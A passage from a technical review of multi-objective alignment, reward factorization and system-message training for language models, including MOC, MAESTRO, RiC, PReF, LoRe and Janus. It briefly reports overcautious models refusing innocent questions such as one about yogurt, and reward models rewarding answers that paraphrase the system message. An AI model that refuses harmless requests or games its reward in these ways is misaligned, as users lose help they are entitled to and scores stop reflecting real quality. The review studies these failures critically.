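c₁ · w · J − c₂ · max(0, MSE(R, w) − φ)

Here J contains the usual reinforcement learning objective for each reward, R contains the average rewards, and MSE is the mean squared difference between R and w. The tolerance φ is set to 0.1. The first part is the usual weighted sum. The second penalizes the model when its rewards are too far from the weights, so a weight of 0.7 is also a target of 0.7 for a rescaled reward. The algorithm recalculates c₁ and c₂ during training, using a low-compute approximation to the combination of gradients that improves both parts at once.

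He and colleagues motivate the second part with a toy problem in which a fisherman spends each step either fishing or gathering wood. On the Pareto front, the fish and wood collected always add up to about 100. With weights of 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish, gathering only wood scores 60, while splitting the time evenly scores 50. Maximizing the weighted sum therefore means gathering only wood whenever its weight is above one half, and only fishing whenever it is below. The goal of MOC is instead a mixture in proportion to the weights, here 60 wood and 40 fish, and a single trained model followed the requested proportions closely.

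Whether this counts as better interpolation depends on what the user means by the weights. The mixture of 60 and 40 is worth only 52 to a user whose preference is the weighted sum, so she should want the jump. A user who expects the behaviour to change gradually with the weights will prefer MOC. In language models, the KL penalty already smooths the jump to some extent because it keeps every response near its reference probability.

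On the eleven weightings used in training, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, MOC had the largest hypervolumes in the comparison, at 10.220 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 14.176 for humour and helpfulness. He and colleagues then drew four sets of weightings that were not in training. For each weighting, they divided a random whole number from 1 to 100 by 100 to get the first weight, and subtracted that from 1 to get the second. They also report Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the order of the rewards matches the order of the weights. It is 1 when every pair of weightings is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. The table gives the hypervolume with tau in brackets.

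| Objectives and method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humour–helpful, MOC | 17.034 (1.0) | 19.697 (1.0) | 17.441 (1.0) | 19.045 (1.0) |
| Humour–helpful, RiC | 16.660 (0.8) | 16.303 (0.8) | 16.304 (1.0) | 16.551 (1.0) |
| Harmless–helpful, MOC | 15.038 (1.0) | 14.139 (1.0) | 13.324 (1.0) | 15.557 (1.0) |
| Harmless–helpful, RiC | 9.463 (0.6) | 10.447 (0.8) | 9.342 (0.8) | 9.726 (1.0) |

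MOC put every held-out weighting in the right order, and RiC made a few mistakes. The tau values move in steps of 0.2, as expected with about five weightings per set, so one pair in the wrong order would explain a score of 0.8.

He and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade on unseen weightings. That is plausible, but the hypervolumes don't establish it. They warn against comparing the hypervolumes for unseen weightings with those for trained ones, because the random sets do not span the whole front. But all eight MOC values are higher than their trained counterparts, and a narrower span would not raise hypervolume, so the two calculations probably used different reference points. The perfect ordering and the lead over RiC are better evidence for the conclusion.

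The test is also easy, because training covered every multiple of 0.1, so no new weighting could be more than 0.05 from a trained one. Training included the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every valid weighting lies between trained ones. He and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their test as one of continuous interpolation, to which extrapolation does not apply. A prompt with weights of (1.3, −0.3) would be extrapolation, but they treat only vectors on the simplex as valid.

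### Which weightings to train on

The best choice of training weightings depends on the pair of axes, and an even grid is not always best. Lee and colleagues drew weightings at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative weights that sum to one. They compared three pairs of parameter values for two axes. With (5, 5), most draws are balanced; with (0.5, 0.5), most put nearly all the weight on one axis; and with (1, 1), all weightings are equally likely. Of these three, (5, 5) worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness. It was the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front shrank to a small region, and (0.5, 0.5) recovered most of the range.

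A model can score well on average and still do badly on some weightings. Suppose a tenth of the simplex is hard, and a change to the model raises the score by 1 on the easy part and lowers it by 1 on the hard part. The average rises by 0.8, so a method that maximizes the average will accept the change.

MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training, starting from (1, 1). At every step, the current model answers a few prompts at weightings drawn from the distribution. The algorithm shifts the distribution towards the weightings where the responses scored worst, then draws new weightings from it and trains on those. It compares responses by something close to their rank within the batch, so that no single reward's scale dominates the shift.

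The natural test is a method's weighted reward at the weighting where it performs worst. Lee and colleagues measured this over eleven weightings and averaged five runs. The methods they tested included Panacea, which trains a single model with a fixed distribution of weightings, and Bone Soups, a variant of rewarded soups that averages specialist models trained on mixed rewards.

| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary–faithful |
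| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |
| RiC | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |

On the two assistant tasks, MAESTRO's lead is large compared with the variation between runs, which was below 0.13 for every method. MAESTRO also had the smallest gap between its scores on its best and worst weightings. A small gap is weak evidence by itself, because a model that ignores the weights can have one too. On harmlessness and helpfulness, Panacea's gap (1.245) was nearly as small as MAESTRO's (1.161), but its worst score was less than half of MAESTRO's.

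The advantage disappears on summaries. Bone Soups had the best worst-case score, and MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume, 1.478 to 1.470, is far smaller than its variation between runs. The two rewards barely conflict on this task, so no region of the simplex is much harder than any other and the choice of training weightings hardly matters.

When Lee and colleagues removed the short description of each objective from the prompt and left only the percentages, the model covered less of the extremes, especially for humour and helpfulness. The percentages were the same in both versions, so the descriptions gave the model some information about what a high weight should look like.

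Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make another objection to fixed training weightings in *Meta-Aligner*. They argue that training rigidly on the requested trade-off wastes responses that miss it, since these are often good examples of a different trade-off. They train a small second network to propose a weight vector for each prompt, and adjust it partly towards the trade-off that the model's responses actually made. This could give smoother coverage between weightings. But the second network chooses the weights from the prompt during training, so it would propose the same weights for two users who ask the same question but have different values.

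### Requesting more than the data contain

With target scores, a user can try to extrapolate by typing a larger number. Yang and colleagues trained a model on a single reward and requested a range of scores from it. Its responses scored higher when they requested higher scores, and they write that the model has the potential to extrapolate to larger ones.

To see the limits of this, consider what supervised training on scores teaches. Write p(y | x) for how often response y follows prompt x in the data, and p(s | x) for how often a response to x has the scores s. A model that fits the data perfectly gives each response the probability

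P(y | x, s) = p(y | x) / p(s | x) if r(x, y) = s, and 0 otherwise

The model picks among the responses that have the requested scores, in proportion to how often each appears in the data. If no response has those scores, the formula becomes 0 / 0. The training objective then does not constrain the model, so its behaviour depends on how the network generalizes, and it might produce its best response or an odd one.

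This can happen even when each number is within its normal range. In the student's case, with scores from 0 to 1, a request for (1, 1) combines the best score of the full account with the best score of the warning, and no reply has both. The p = ∞ rule generates this request at equal weights. A user who chooses equal weights is interpolating between weights, but the resulting pair of targets lies outside the model's training data. The problem gets worse the more the rewards conflict, as harmlessness and helpfulness usually do in dialogue.

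RiC's online stage is a sensible way to address this. It asks the model for responses with scores near the front, then trains on the best ones, so the training data moves closer to requests that were at first extrapolations. The gain is limited by what the model can already write on request. He et al. similarly argue that RiC cannot push the front outwards as reinforcement learning does, because it has no explicit step that improves the model beyond its examples.

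Requests for very high scores also select for the reward model's mistakes. Suppose that the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The average true quality of responses that score s is then s / 2. A response that scores 4 is on average 2 points better than the mean response, and the other 2 points are error, but the language model learns to reproduce both parts.

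Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they rescored every method's responses with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods based on reinforcement learning. They attribute RiC's result to its training, in which it learns to hit specific values of particular reward models and so depends on them more than the other methods do.

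### Past the trained models

With parameters, extrapolation means choosing mixing proportions outside the simplex. For example, proportions of 1.3 for the helpfulness specialist and −0.3 for the harmlessness specialist give a model on the line through both, beyond the helpfulness specialist by 30% of the distance between them. A developer can also scale up a single specialist's change from the starting model, for instance by a factor of 1.5. Both methods always produce a network without further training.

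A rough calculation shows what such a network would do. Let dᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ be the change that training made to specialist i. For small changes, the log-probability of a response shifts in proportion to the change in parameters. If specialist i has reached the exact solution for its reward, then dᵢ shifts log π₀(y | x) by rᵢ(x, y) / β, apart from a term that is the same for all responses. The combination λ₁d₁ + … + λ_N d_N shifts it by

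(λ₁r₁(x, y) + … + λ_N r_N(x, y)) / β

which gives the exact solution for weights equal to λ. Nothing in this calculation requires λ to be positive. Proportions of (1.3, −0.3) would produce the ideal model for weights of (1.3, −0.3), and multiplying a specialist's change by 1.5 would have the same effect as dividing β by 1.5.

The calculation is only reliable near the starting model, and extrapolation moves away from it. The quadratic example shows the effect of curvature in the rewards. Moving from the helpfulness specialist to the harmlessness specialist lowered helpfulness by 4 points. Suppose the reverse move lowers harmlessness by 4 points. Extrapolating half that distance beyond the helpfulness specialist lowers helpfulness by 1 point, because that specialist was already at the peak, and puts harmlessness 9 points below its own peak instead of 4. The extrapolated model is therefore worse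 on both measures than the helpfulness specialist.

Extrapolation can only raise helpfulness if the specialist stopped short of the peak, for example because the developer ended training early or set a high KL penalty. Suppose the peak is a quarter of the distance past the specialist. Helpfulness then rises up to that point and falls after it, returning to the specialist's level at half the distance. Harmlessness falls the whole way. So the axis with the negative proportion should degrade first, and the axis the user wanted more of should follow once the model passes its peak. A developer cannot tell from the parameters where the peak is, and has to test a few values.

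Bone Soups provides some indirect evidence from language models. It trains each specialist on a mixture of rewards, such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so that the specialists learn about trade-offs. To serve a user with weights of (1, 0), the merge has to go beyond the trained mixtures. The proportions that make the specialists' weightings add up to the user's are 1.75 and −0.75. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Bone Soups with these mixtures did better than ordinary rewarded soups on all three tasks, with a hypervolume of 9.475 compared with 8.790 on harmlessness and helpfulness.

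However, the method's front collapsed for some mixtures, especially 0.6 and 0.4, which the original Bone Soups paper had recommended. With that mixture, the same arithmetic gives a user at (1, 0) proportions of 3 and −2. The two specialists would be close together and the merge would have to go far past them, which may be why it failed, although Lee and colleagues do not test this explanation. They also left out the original method's separate extrapolation step because the released code tuned its settings on data that overlapped with the training set, so any gain from that step could partly reflect the overlap.

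The most explicit claim for parameter extrapolation comes from outside language modelling. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) generate traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars. They train two models from the same starting point, one to favour dangerous behaviour by another vehicle and one to favour realistic driving, then take weighted averages of their parameters to get behaviour in between. They state that the same approach can extrapolate beyond the two models to create more extreme scenarios for stress tests.

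Strange outputs matter less in stress testing than in most uses, because an engineer who wants extreme behaviour loses little if a few scenarios are strange. The system of Nie and colleagues also generates several candidates each time and keeps the one that scores best on the user's own weighting. Even so, the danger predicted by the quadratic example remains. Nie and colleagues describe earlier methods that optimized only for collisions and produced cars that spin on the spot or make impossible turns. Someone asking an assistant about cleaning products has less use for an extreme answer and usually sees only one answer.

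A language model can behave badly even at weightings inside the simplex. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on Anthropic's data, when weighted mostly toward harmlessness, refused innocent questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, but an independent reward model gave them low ones. Under independent scoring, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both axes. Raising the harmlessness weight to 1.3, outside the simplex, would give even more influence to a score that had already stopped measuring what the user wanted.

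## Can a mixture of trained axes serve a reward that was left out of training?

A user's reward will rarely be an exact weighted sum of the rewards that developers trained on. A mixture might still serve the user well if it comes close enough to that reward. Researchers can test this by scoring mixtures on a reward that was left out of training.

### Captions scored on other metrics

The most detailed test of this kind is a 2023 study of image captioning by Rame and colleagues. They used standard metrics that compare a machine's caption with captions people wrote for the same image. BLEU1 measures the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human captions, and BLEU4 does the same for runs of four words. ROUGE puts more emphasis on how much of the human captions the machine's caption covers. METEOR credits synonyms, and CIDEr gives more weight to rarer words. The metrics can conflict,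 since a shorter, more precise caption can raise BLEU and lower ROUGE.

Every experiment started from the same captioning network, which its developers had already tuned for CIDEr. Rame and colleagues tuned one copy for BLEU1 and another for ROUGE, then averaged the copies' parameters in proportions 1 − λ and λ. The averaged networks did as well on BLEU1 and ROUGE as networks trained separately on weighted sums of the two, and both sets had a hypervolume of 0.140.

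They then scored the averages on the other metrics. The scores were concave in λ, and some mixtures scored higher than either specialist. The best λ depended on how closely the held-out metric resembled each trained one. BLEU2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, was highest at small λ, near the BLEU1 specialist.

In an appendix, Rame and colleagues replaced ROUGE with other metrics and again found that the best λ depended on similarity. They also trained networks directly on weighted sums of BLEU1 and ROUGE, without merging, and got similar curves. Averaging can itself improve a network by cancelling out random errors from training, and when they averaged networks tuned for the same metric, the main effect was lower variance. But the curves were similar without averaging, so the balance between the two rewards probably explains much of the gain.

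They also merged more than two networks, using specialists for BLEU1, BLEU4, ROUGE and METEOR. The starting network served as the CIDEr specialist, because a second round of CIDEr training had not improved any metric. They averaged between one and five of these networks in equal parts and scored each average on all five metrics, so every average of fewer than five left out at least one metric. With each added specialist, the average did well on more metrics. The average of all five beat the starting network, which was then the state of the art, on every metric except CIDEr. The scores appear only in charts, so the size of each gain is hard to judge.

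### Near and distant preferences

All five metrics compare the words of a caption with those of human captions, so a caption that names the right objects tends to score higher on all of them. A specialist trained on one metric has therefore learned much of what the others reward. Every specialist also started from a network tuned for CIDEr, so CIDEr was not really held out. An average of two specialists' weights is no farther from that starting network than the farther specialist is, so it may score well on CIDEr partly because it has kept more of the earlier training.

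The shape of the curves is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the simplified case from earlier, where each reward falls off quadratically from its own best model, any held-out reward gives a concave curve along the line between two specialists, however far away its best model is. For example, suppose the specialists are at (0, 0) and (2, 0) on a map of the parameters, the best model for the held-out reward is at (0.5, h), and the reward falls by the squared distance from that model. At a point (x, 0) on the line, the reward is then (x − 0.5)² + h² below its maximum, so changing h raises or lowers the curve without changing its shape.

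| h | Shortfall of first specialist | Shortfall of second specialist | Shortfall of best mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 25.25 | 27.25 | 25 |

In both rows the best mixture is at λ = 0.25 and beats the better specialist by 0.25. This gain halves the shortfall in the first row but removes only about 1% of it in the second. Because the two curves have exactly the same shape, a researcher can tell them apart only by training a model on the held-out reward itself and measuring how much better it does.

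An off-axis preference is like the second row. The student who wants to learn through leading questions might find that a mixture of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model suits her slightly better than either one alone, but still never get a leading question. Nothing in the captioning results suggests that mixing would help her more than this.

Even closely related rewards may transfer in only one direction. Rame and colleagues tuned an image generator for two models of visual appeal, one trained on a large set of rated images and the other on a smaller mix of real-life and manga images. Tuning for the first model also raised scores on the second, but the generator tuned for the second model scored poorly on the first.

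### Finding the mixture

Even if a good mixture exists, it still has to be found. One way is the search over sample prompts that Rame and colleagues propose, which needs no further training. When a user's reward was a known weighted sum of BLEU1 and ROUGE, setting the proportions to those weights also came close to the best result. A new preference has no such known weights, so the proportions have to be found by search.

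The search is easy in captioning because a formula scores every caption, but the student would have to judge the replies herself. With two axes and steps of 0.1 there are 11 mixtures, so twenty prompts would give her 220 replies to read. With three axes there are 66 mixtures and 1,320 replies, and with five axes there are 1,001 mixtures.

A user's time is better spent comparing pairs of replies, because each comparison is evidence about every possible weight vector. Her reward in the Bradley-Terry formula is w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of a reply's scores on the axes and w is her weight vector. When the axes are fixed, finding w is a logistic regression with one unknown per axis and no misleading local optima.

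### Learning the axes from many users

Reward factorization learns the axes from data as well as the weights. Developers collect comparisons from many users, record who made each one, and fit φ and every user's weights together. For a new user, they freeze φ and fit only that user's weights. Each axis is a direction along which the users in the data differed or agreed, and it has no name in advance.

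*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a system that also chooses which pairs of replies to show a new user. It picks the pairs for which its prediction is most uncertain, and 15 such comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 comparisons per user, using more than about six axes helped little.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested mostly on users simulated by language models. In one dataset, each of 84 users had two traits, such as a liking for short or formal answers. For simulated users left out of training, replies personalized by PReF beat unpersonalized ones 77% of the time after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. They also ran a study with 28 volunteers, using axes learned from the simulated users. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalized reply to GPT-4o's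 default 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is good evidence that the axes captured something that real people care about. But the study did not test a single adjustment shared by all volunteers, so some of the gain may reflect tastes they had in common.

PReF also did better than written preferences on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, many of whom had described how an assistant should behave. Replies steered by those descriptions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five comparisons. However, language models both made the comparisons PReF learned from and judged the final replies, which may have favoured PReF over text written by the real participants.

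Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, keep each user's weights on the simplex and choose between 2 and 50 axes by validation. Each axis is a linear function of the internal representation, or embedding, that an existing reward model computes for a reply. They report these accuracies in predicting the choices of users who were not in training:

| Data | Comparisons per new user | One reward model for all | LoRe |
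| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM users are simulated, and each one's reward is a weighted sum of the same ten reward models. With enough axes, a mixture can therefore represent any new user's reward, so the test measures how well a method finds the weights and cannot show what happens when an axis is missing.

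### Do personal weights help real users?

The PRISM result is now in doubt. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a formatting error in LoRe's released code. The code passed chosen replies to the model as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could tell them apart by punctuation alone in both training and test data. Fixing this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe starts from. The 98% differs from LoRe's published figures, but Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated the error had affected those too.

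Eldagla and colleagues then tested their own method, which splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They used 200 users from Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, and the median user had 225 comparisons. The method predicted users' choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the original reward model. Setting every personal part to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so essentially all the gain came from the shared part.

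Personal weights did not help new users either. With the shared weights alone, accuracy on 60 unseen users was 66.6%. Fitting personal weights lowered it to 65.4% after 5 comparisons and 66.1% after 50. On PRISM, personal weights gave no reliable gain for the users included in training.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether this result could arise because the method cannot detect personal tastes. They gave half the users in the PRISM data an artificial preference and the other half the opposite preference. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong preference of this form. They acknowledge that it could have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

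Another explanation is that the weights are poorly estimated. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for fitting each user in isolation and producing a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. Poor estimation could explain bad results for users with 5 comparisons, but it is a less convincing explanation for users with more than 200.

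The embeddings may be a bigger problem. Both LoRe and the method of Eldagla and colleagues build their axes from the embeddings of a reward model trained without regard to who made each choice. Those embeddings may lack details on which people differ. The planted preference does not rule this out, because the researchers put it directly into the embeddings.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. It applies the linear formula of the successor-feature papers to human raters. The researchers simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. They trained a whole network to produce 32 axes, without specifying the properties. With ten comparisons from each of 500 held-out users, the network predicted their choices about 70% of the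 time. When the researchers instead fitted personal weights to features from a reward model that did not distinguish raters, the result was no better than without personalization.

Barreto and colleagues also ran the closest counterpart to the captioning test. They treated eight or ten existing reward models as users, learned axes from all but one, and fitted weights for the remaining one from 50 comparisons. In most cases their method matched or clearly beat the two baselines. The same caution applies as with captions, because these reward models mostly judge general quality and tend to agree. The researchers had to remove the examples on which no more than two reward models disagreed with the rest.

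### A user whom the axes miss

The leading questions and the rambling half-answer both score (0.4, 0.4) on the student's two axes, so her fitted weights stay the same however many times she chooses the questions over the half-answer.

Her other choices do change the weights, but unhelpfully. She also prefers the questions to both the full account, at (1, 0), and the bare warning, at (0, 1). No weights on the simplex can predict both choices. The best fit is equal weights, which give each of her choices a probability of 47.5%. If the method allows negative weights, (−1, −1) predicts both correctly, but a vague non-answer scored highest under those weights. Her fitted weights can therefore predict most of her past choices and still produce replies she does not want.

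Negative weights do solve a different problem, serving two users with opposite tastes on the same axis. On simulated users, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe with one axis scored 51%, no better than chance, while their method, which allows negative weights, scored 89%. LoRe also scored 89% with two axes, since the second axis can be the reverse of the first.

### Adding an axis

The remaining remedy is to train a new axis for the missing preference, and the main difficulty is collecting enough data. Shenfeld and colleagues say a reward model usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far more than one user will provide. Some preferences are easier to add. Barreto and colleagues note that a developer can add handcrafted features to a linear reward. For example, a simple program can count the question marks in a reply, though it can't measure whether the questions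 teach anything.

If the developer hopes to learn the new axis from users' comparisons, the number of raters matters more than the number of comparisons from each. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a reward model's error in training and its error on the whole population. With m raters who make n comparisons each, the main term of the bound is

√( 2g · (A / n + B) / m )

where A measures how much the error varies within one rater's comparisons, B how much the average error varies between raters, and g depends on the desired confidence. As n grows, A / n vanishes but B remains. If A is 0.09 and B is 0.01, a thousand raters with one comparison each give the same value as a hundred raters with unlimited comparisons. Rare preferences are especially hard to learn. If one user in a hundred wants to learn through questions, a hundred raters will include only one such person on average.

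A new reward model may also add little new information. Eldagla and colleagues measured eleven named concepts, including helpfulness, safety and creativity, in their reward model's embeddings and found that they spanned the equivalent of only about 3.5 independent directions. The directions for safety and "values" were almost the same.

The language model then has to learn to act on the new reward. A rewarded soup needs one more specialist, and the existing ones stay unchanged. Based on Lee and colleagues' measurements, training it would take about nine more GPU hours at their scale. If a model takes the weights in its prompt, as MAESTRO does, the developer has to retrain it with the new axis included.

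Adding a single specialist may not be enough when the new reward conflicts with the old ones. Rame and colleagues trained their image generator with a third reward that scored how safe an image was for general viewing. Averaging the three specialists gave worse results than training one model on all three rewards. They suspect this happened because the rewards conflict, since lower-quality images were less likely to count as unsafe. They suggest first training one model on all the rewards together and then making the specialists from it, which would mean redoing every specialist.

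A developer can avoid training the language model by generating several replies and showing the user the one that scores highest on her reward. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 candidates, and the advantage of the personalized reward grew with the number of candidates. The method can only select from what the model already writes. If one reply in twenty consists of good leading questions, 40 candidates will include at least one such reply about 87% of the time, but if only one in a thousand does, the chance drops to about 4%.

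## How do models trained on thousands of system messages handle values they have not seen?

Training a new reward model for each missing preference takes far more data than one user can supply. She can write the preference down in a minute, but that helps only if the model can act on a description that was not in its training data. In 2024, Lee and colleagues (not the team behind MAESTRO) tried to teach this skill directly by training Janus, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 197,000 system messages.

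### Why variety might help

In early experiments, Lee and colleagues found that open models, unlike proprietary ones, could not adapt to new system messages. They suspected the cause was training, since most open models had seen only one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", in front of every request. A message that never changes doesn't help predict which answer is right, so a model can safely ignore it.

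The proposed remedy borrows from instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained on enough tasks could carry out tasks it had not been trained on. Lee and colleagues expected preferences to work the same way, so that a model trained on enough different system messages would learn to follow new ones.

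Supervised training on such data lowers the average of

−log π(y | s, x)

where s is the system message, x is the user's request and y is an answer that suits both. In the Janus data, each request comes with three different messages and three different answers. The request alone does not determine which of the three answers is right, so the model does better if it uses the message.

This objective does not use a list of axes, so the model can use a system message to distinguish the student's leading questions from the rambling half-answer, provided it has learned what such a message requires.

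### From 107 values to 197,000 messages

The researchers sampled 100,000 of 1.27 million requests from five existing datasets. Many requests already contained a preference, such as an instruction to answer as if to a five-year-old. A simple text filter removed these, which left 65,653.

They then wrote descriptions of 107 values by hand and sorted them into 18 subdimensions of four dimensions:

| Dimension | Some subdimensions | Some hand-written values |
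| --- | --- | --- |
| Style | Formality, tone, format | Informal, funny, step-by-step, interactive |
| Background knowledge | Novice, intermediate, expert | Limited experience, capable of practical application |
| Informativeness | Depth, creativity, practicality | Nuanced insights, original, tailored examples |
| Harmlessness | Accuracy, morality, trustworthiness | No severe errors, culturally inclusive, admits mistakes |

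For each request, GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, received a randomly chosen set of hand-written values as an example and wrote a new set suited to the request, with one value per dimension. It did this three times, turned each new set into a system message of about a paragraph, and wrote an answer to fit each message. This produced 196,956 system messages, built from nearly 800,000 distinct value descriptions in 6,027 subdimensions.

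In one example, a user wants a Python function that finds which of two strings is longer. The system message describes the model as a Python mentor who writes for people who understand basic programming, likes to present several solutions and cares about the ethics of code. GPT-4 Turbo answers with a one-line comparison, then a longer version that gives the result in words.

The four dimensions kept the preferences sensible. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences freely for ten requests, some were more specific to the topic, but others were irrelevant. For a mathematics problem that mentioned apples, it produced a preference about nutritional benefits. The drawback of using the dimensions is that all the messages have the same four-part structure.

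The dataset was too large to read in full, so a small model from Meta rated a sample of 20,000 messages from 1 to 5. The average scores were 3.74 for relevance and specificity and 4.01 for coherence. The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, an open model with no instruction tuning, to reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

### The test with new messages

For the test, Lee and colleagues took 315 requests from five public benchmarks, excluding any that were in the training data. GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new system messages for each request, a reference answer for each message, and four scoring guides, one per dimension. Annotators checked all 945 items, and the researchers removed 24 bad ones, leaving 921.

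People compared Janus with three other models on 315 of these items, one for each request. Janus won or tied in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4-0613 (the June 2023 version). With 315 items, each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

A tie-or-win rate counts each tie for both models, though, so two equally good models that tied on a fifth of the items and split the rest evenly would each score 60%. Lee and colleagues also give plain win rates of 74.8%, 70.8% and 57.9%, but there they name the third opponent as GPT-4 Turbo. Janus was clearly ahead of the two weaker models on both measures, and its lead over GPT-4 was smaller.

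GPT-4 Turbo also scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the four guides, and the researchers averaged the results:

| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.91 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 4.10 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 |
| Janus | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.35 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | 4.39 |

Janus scored 0.24 points higher than Mistral 7B Instruct, which has the same base model but ordinary instruction tuning. The comparison with GPT-4-0613 is less certain, because Lee and colleagues give its score as 4.10 in one place and 4.27 in another. LLaMA 3 70B Instruct scored highest and was not trained on the Janus data, so a larger model can do at least as well on these messages without that training.

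### How much of the score is steering?

A high score can come from following the message or from writing good answers in general. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues trained four versions of the model. The versions differed in whether the training data included system messages, and whether GPT-4 Turbo had written the answers to suit varied messages or merely to be helpful. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness scored out of 10.

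| System messages in training | Answers in training | Score on new messages | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Default | Helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Varied | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied | Varied | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The score rises by 0.30 from the default message to the full method. Training on the varied answers alone, without system messages, accounts for 0.14 of that rise, and adding the messages accounts for the other 0.16. Some of the 0.16 may not come from steering, because adding the messages also raised the score on MT-Bench, which has no stated preference to follow.

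Comparing training runs with different amounts of data gives limited support to the hypothesis about variety. A version trained on one message per request, a third of the total, scored 4.14, so tripling the number of messages and answers added only 0.03 points. Perhaps 66,000 messages already provide all the variety a model of this size can use, but a test of the hypothesis would need far fewer, such as 100 or 1,000 distinct messages, with the number of answers held fixed.

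The most revealing test removed the system messages but kept the scoring guides, so the judge still rated how well each answer suited a message that Janus could not see. Janus's score fell only slightly. Janus cannot deliberately follow a message it hasn't read, so most of its score must come from qualities it gives its answers anyway. Lee and colleagues present the small drop as a sign of robustness, which is fair if the aim is a good assistant. But the drop is what matters for measuring steering, and the 4.17 score is of little use.

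The scoring method helps explain why the drop was small. Any good answer satisfies many of the values, such as accuracy, clarity and trustworthiness. The four scores are also averaged. If the student asks for questions only and the model gives her a full lecture, it might get 1 for style and 5 on the other three dimensions. Its average would be 4, not far below Janus's overall score.

Oddly, removing the messages hurt Mistral 7B Instruct much more than Janus. This could mean that the model without the special training made more use of them. Another explanation is that some messages help with the task itself. In one test item, the model has to decide whether sunlight filled a room because someone opened the curtains, or the other way round. One of the system messages describes a physics tutor who links opening curtains to sunlight filling a room, which reveals the answer. A weak model might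 benefit from such hints more than a strong one.

A cleaner test would give a model one of a request's three system messages and score its answer with the guides for another. The difference in score between matched and mismatched answers would measure steering, because general quality would raise both scores equally.

Some evidence suggests that Janus responds to the messages. Lee and colleagues measured how much the wording of a model's three answers to the same request overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.23 for Janus, 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo, so Janus varied its answers the most. In the curtains example, its answer to the physics tutor message discusses photons and opaque materials, while its answer to a message about clear logic lists causes and effects. But more varied answers don't necessarily suit the messages better, and a model that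 samples its words at random gives somewhat different answers even to the same message.

DPO training on contrasts between system messages also helped. For each request, the preferred answer was the one GPT-4 Turbo had written for the system message shown, and the rejected answer was one it had written for a different message. Because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both, the answers should differ mainly in how well they fit the message. DPO's implicit reward then depends on the message instead of on a weight vector. DPO raised the score of the model trained on a third of the data from 4.14 to 4.24, a larger gain than ordinary training on the other two thirds gave.

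A reward of this kind is easy to exploit. Lee and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the same pairs and found that it learned to give higher scores to answers that paraphrased the system message. To prevent this, they added comparisons about general helpfulness to its training. The judge in the main test might have a similar weakness. For instance, Janus's answer to the message about logic opens by saying that it is important to analyse the events logically.

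### How new were the values?

None of the 921 test messages appeared in the training data. To check this, Lee and colleagues compared training and test messages with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. The maximum was 0.28 and the average was 0.17, which is lower than the average of about 0.21 between preference descriptions within the training data. They conclude that the test represents unseen tasks.

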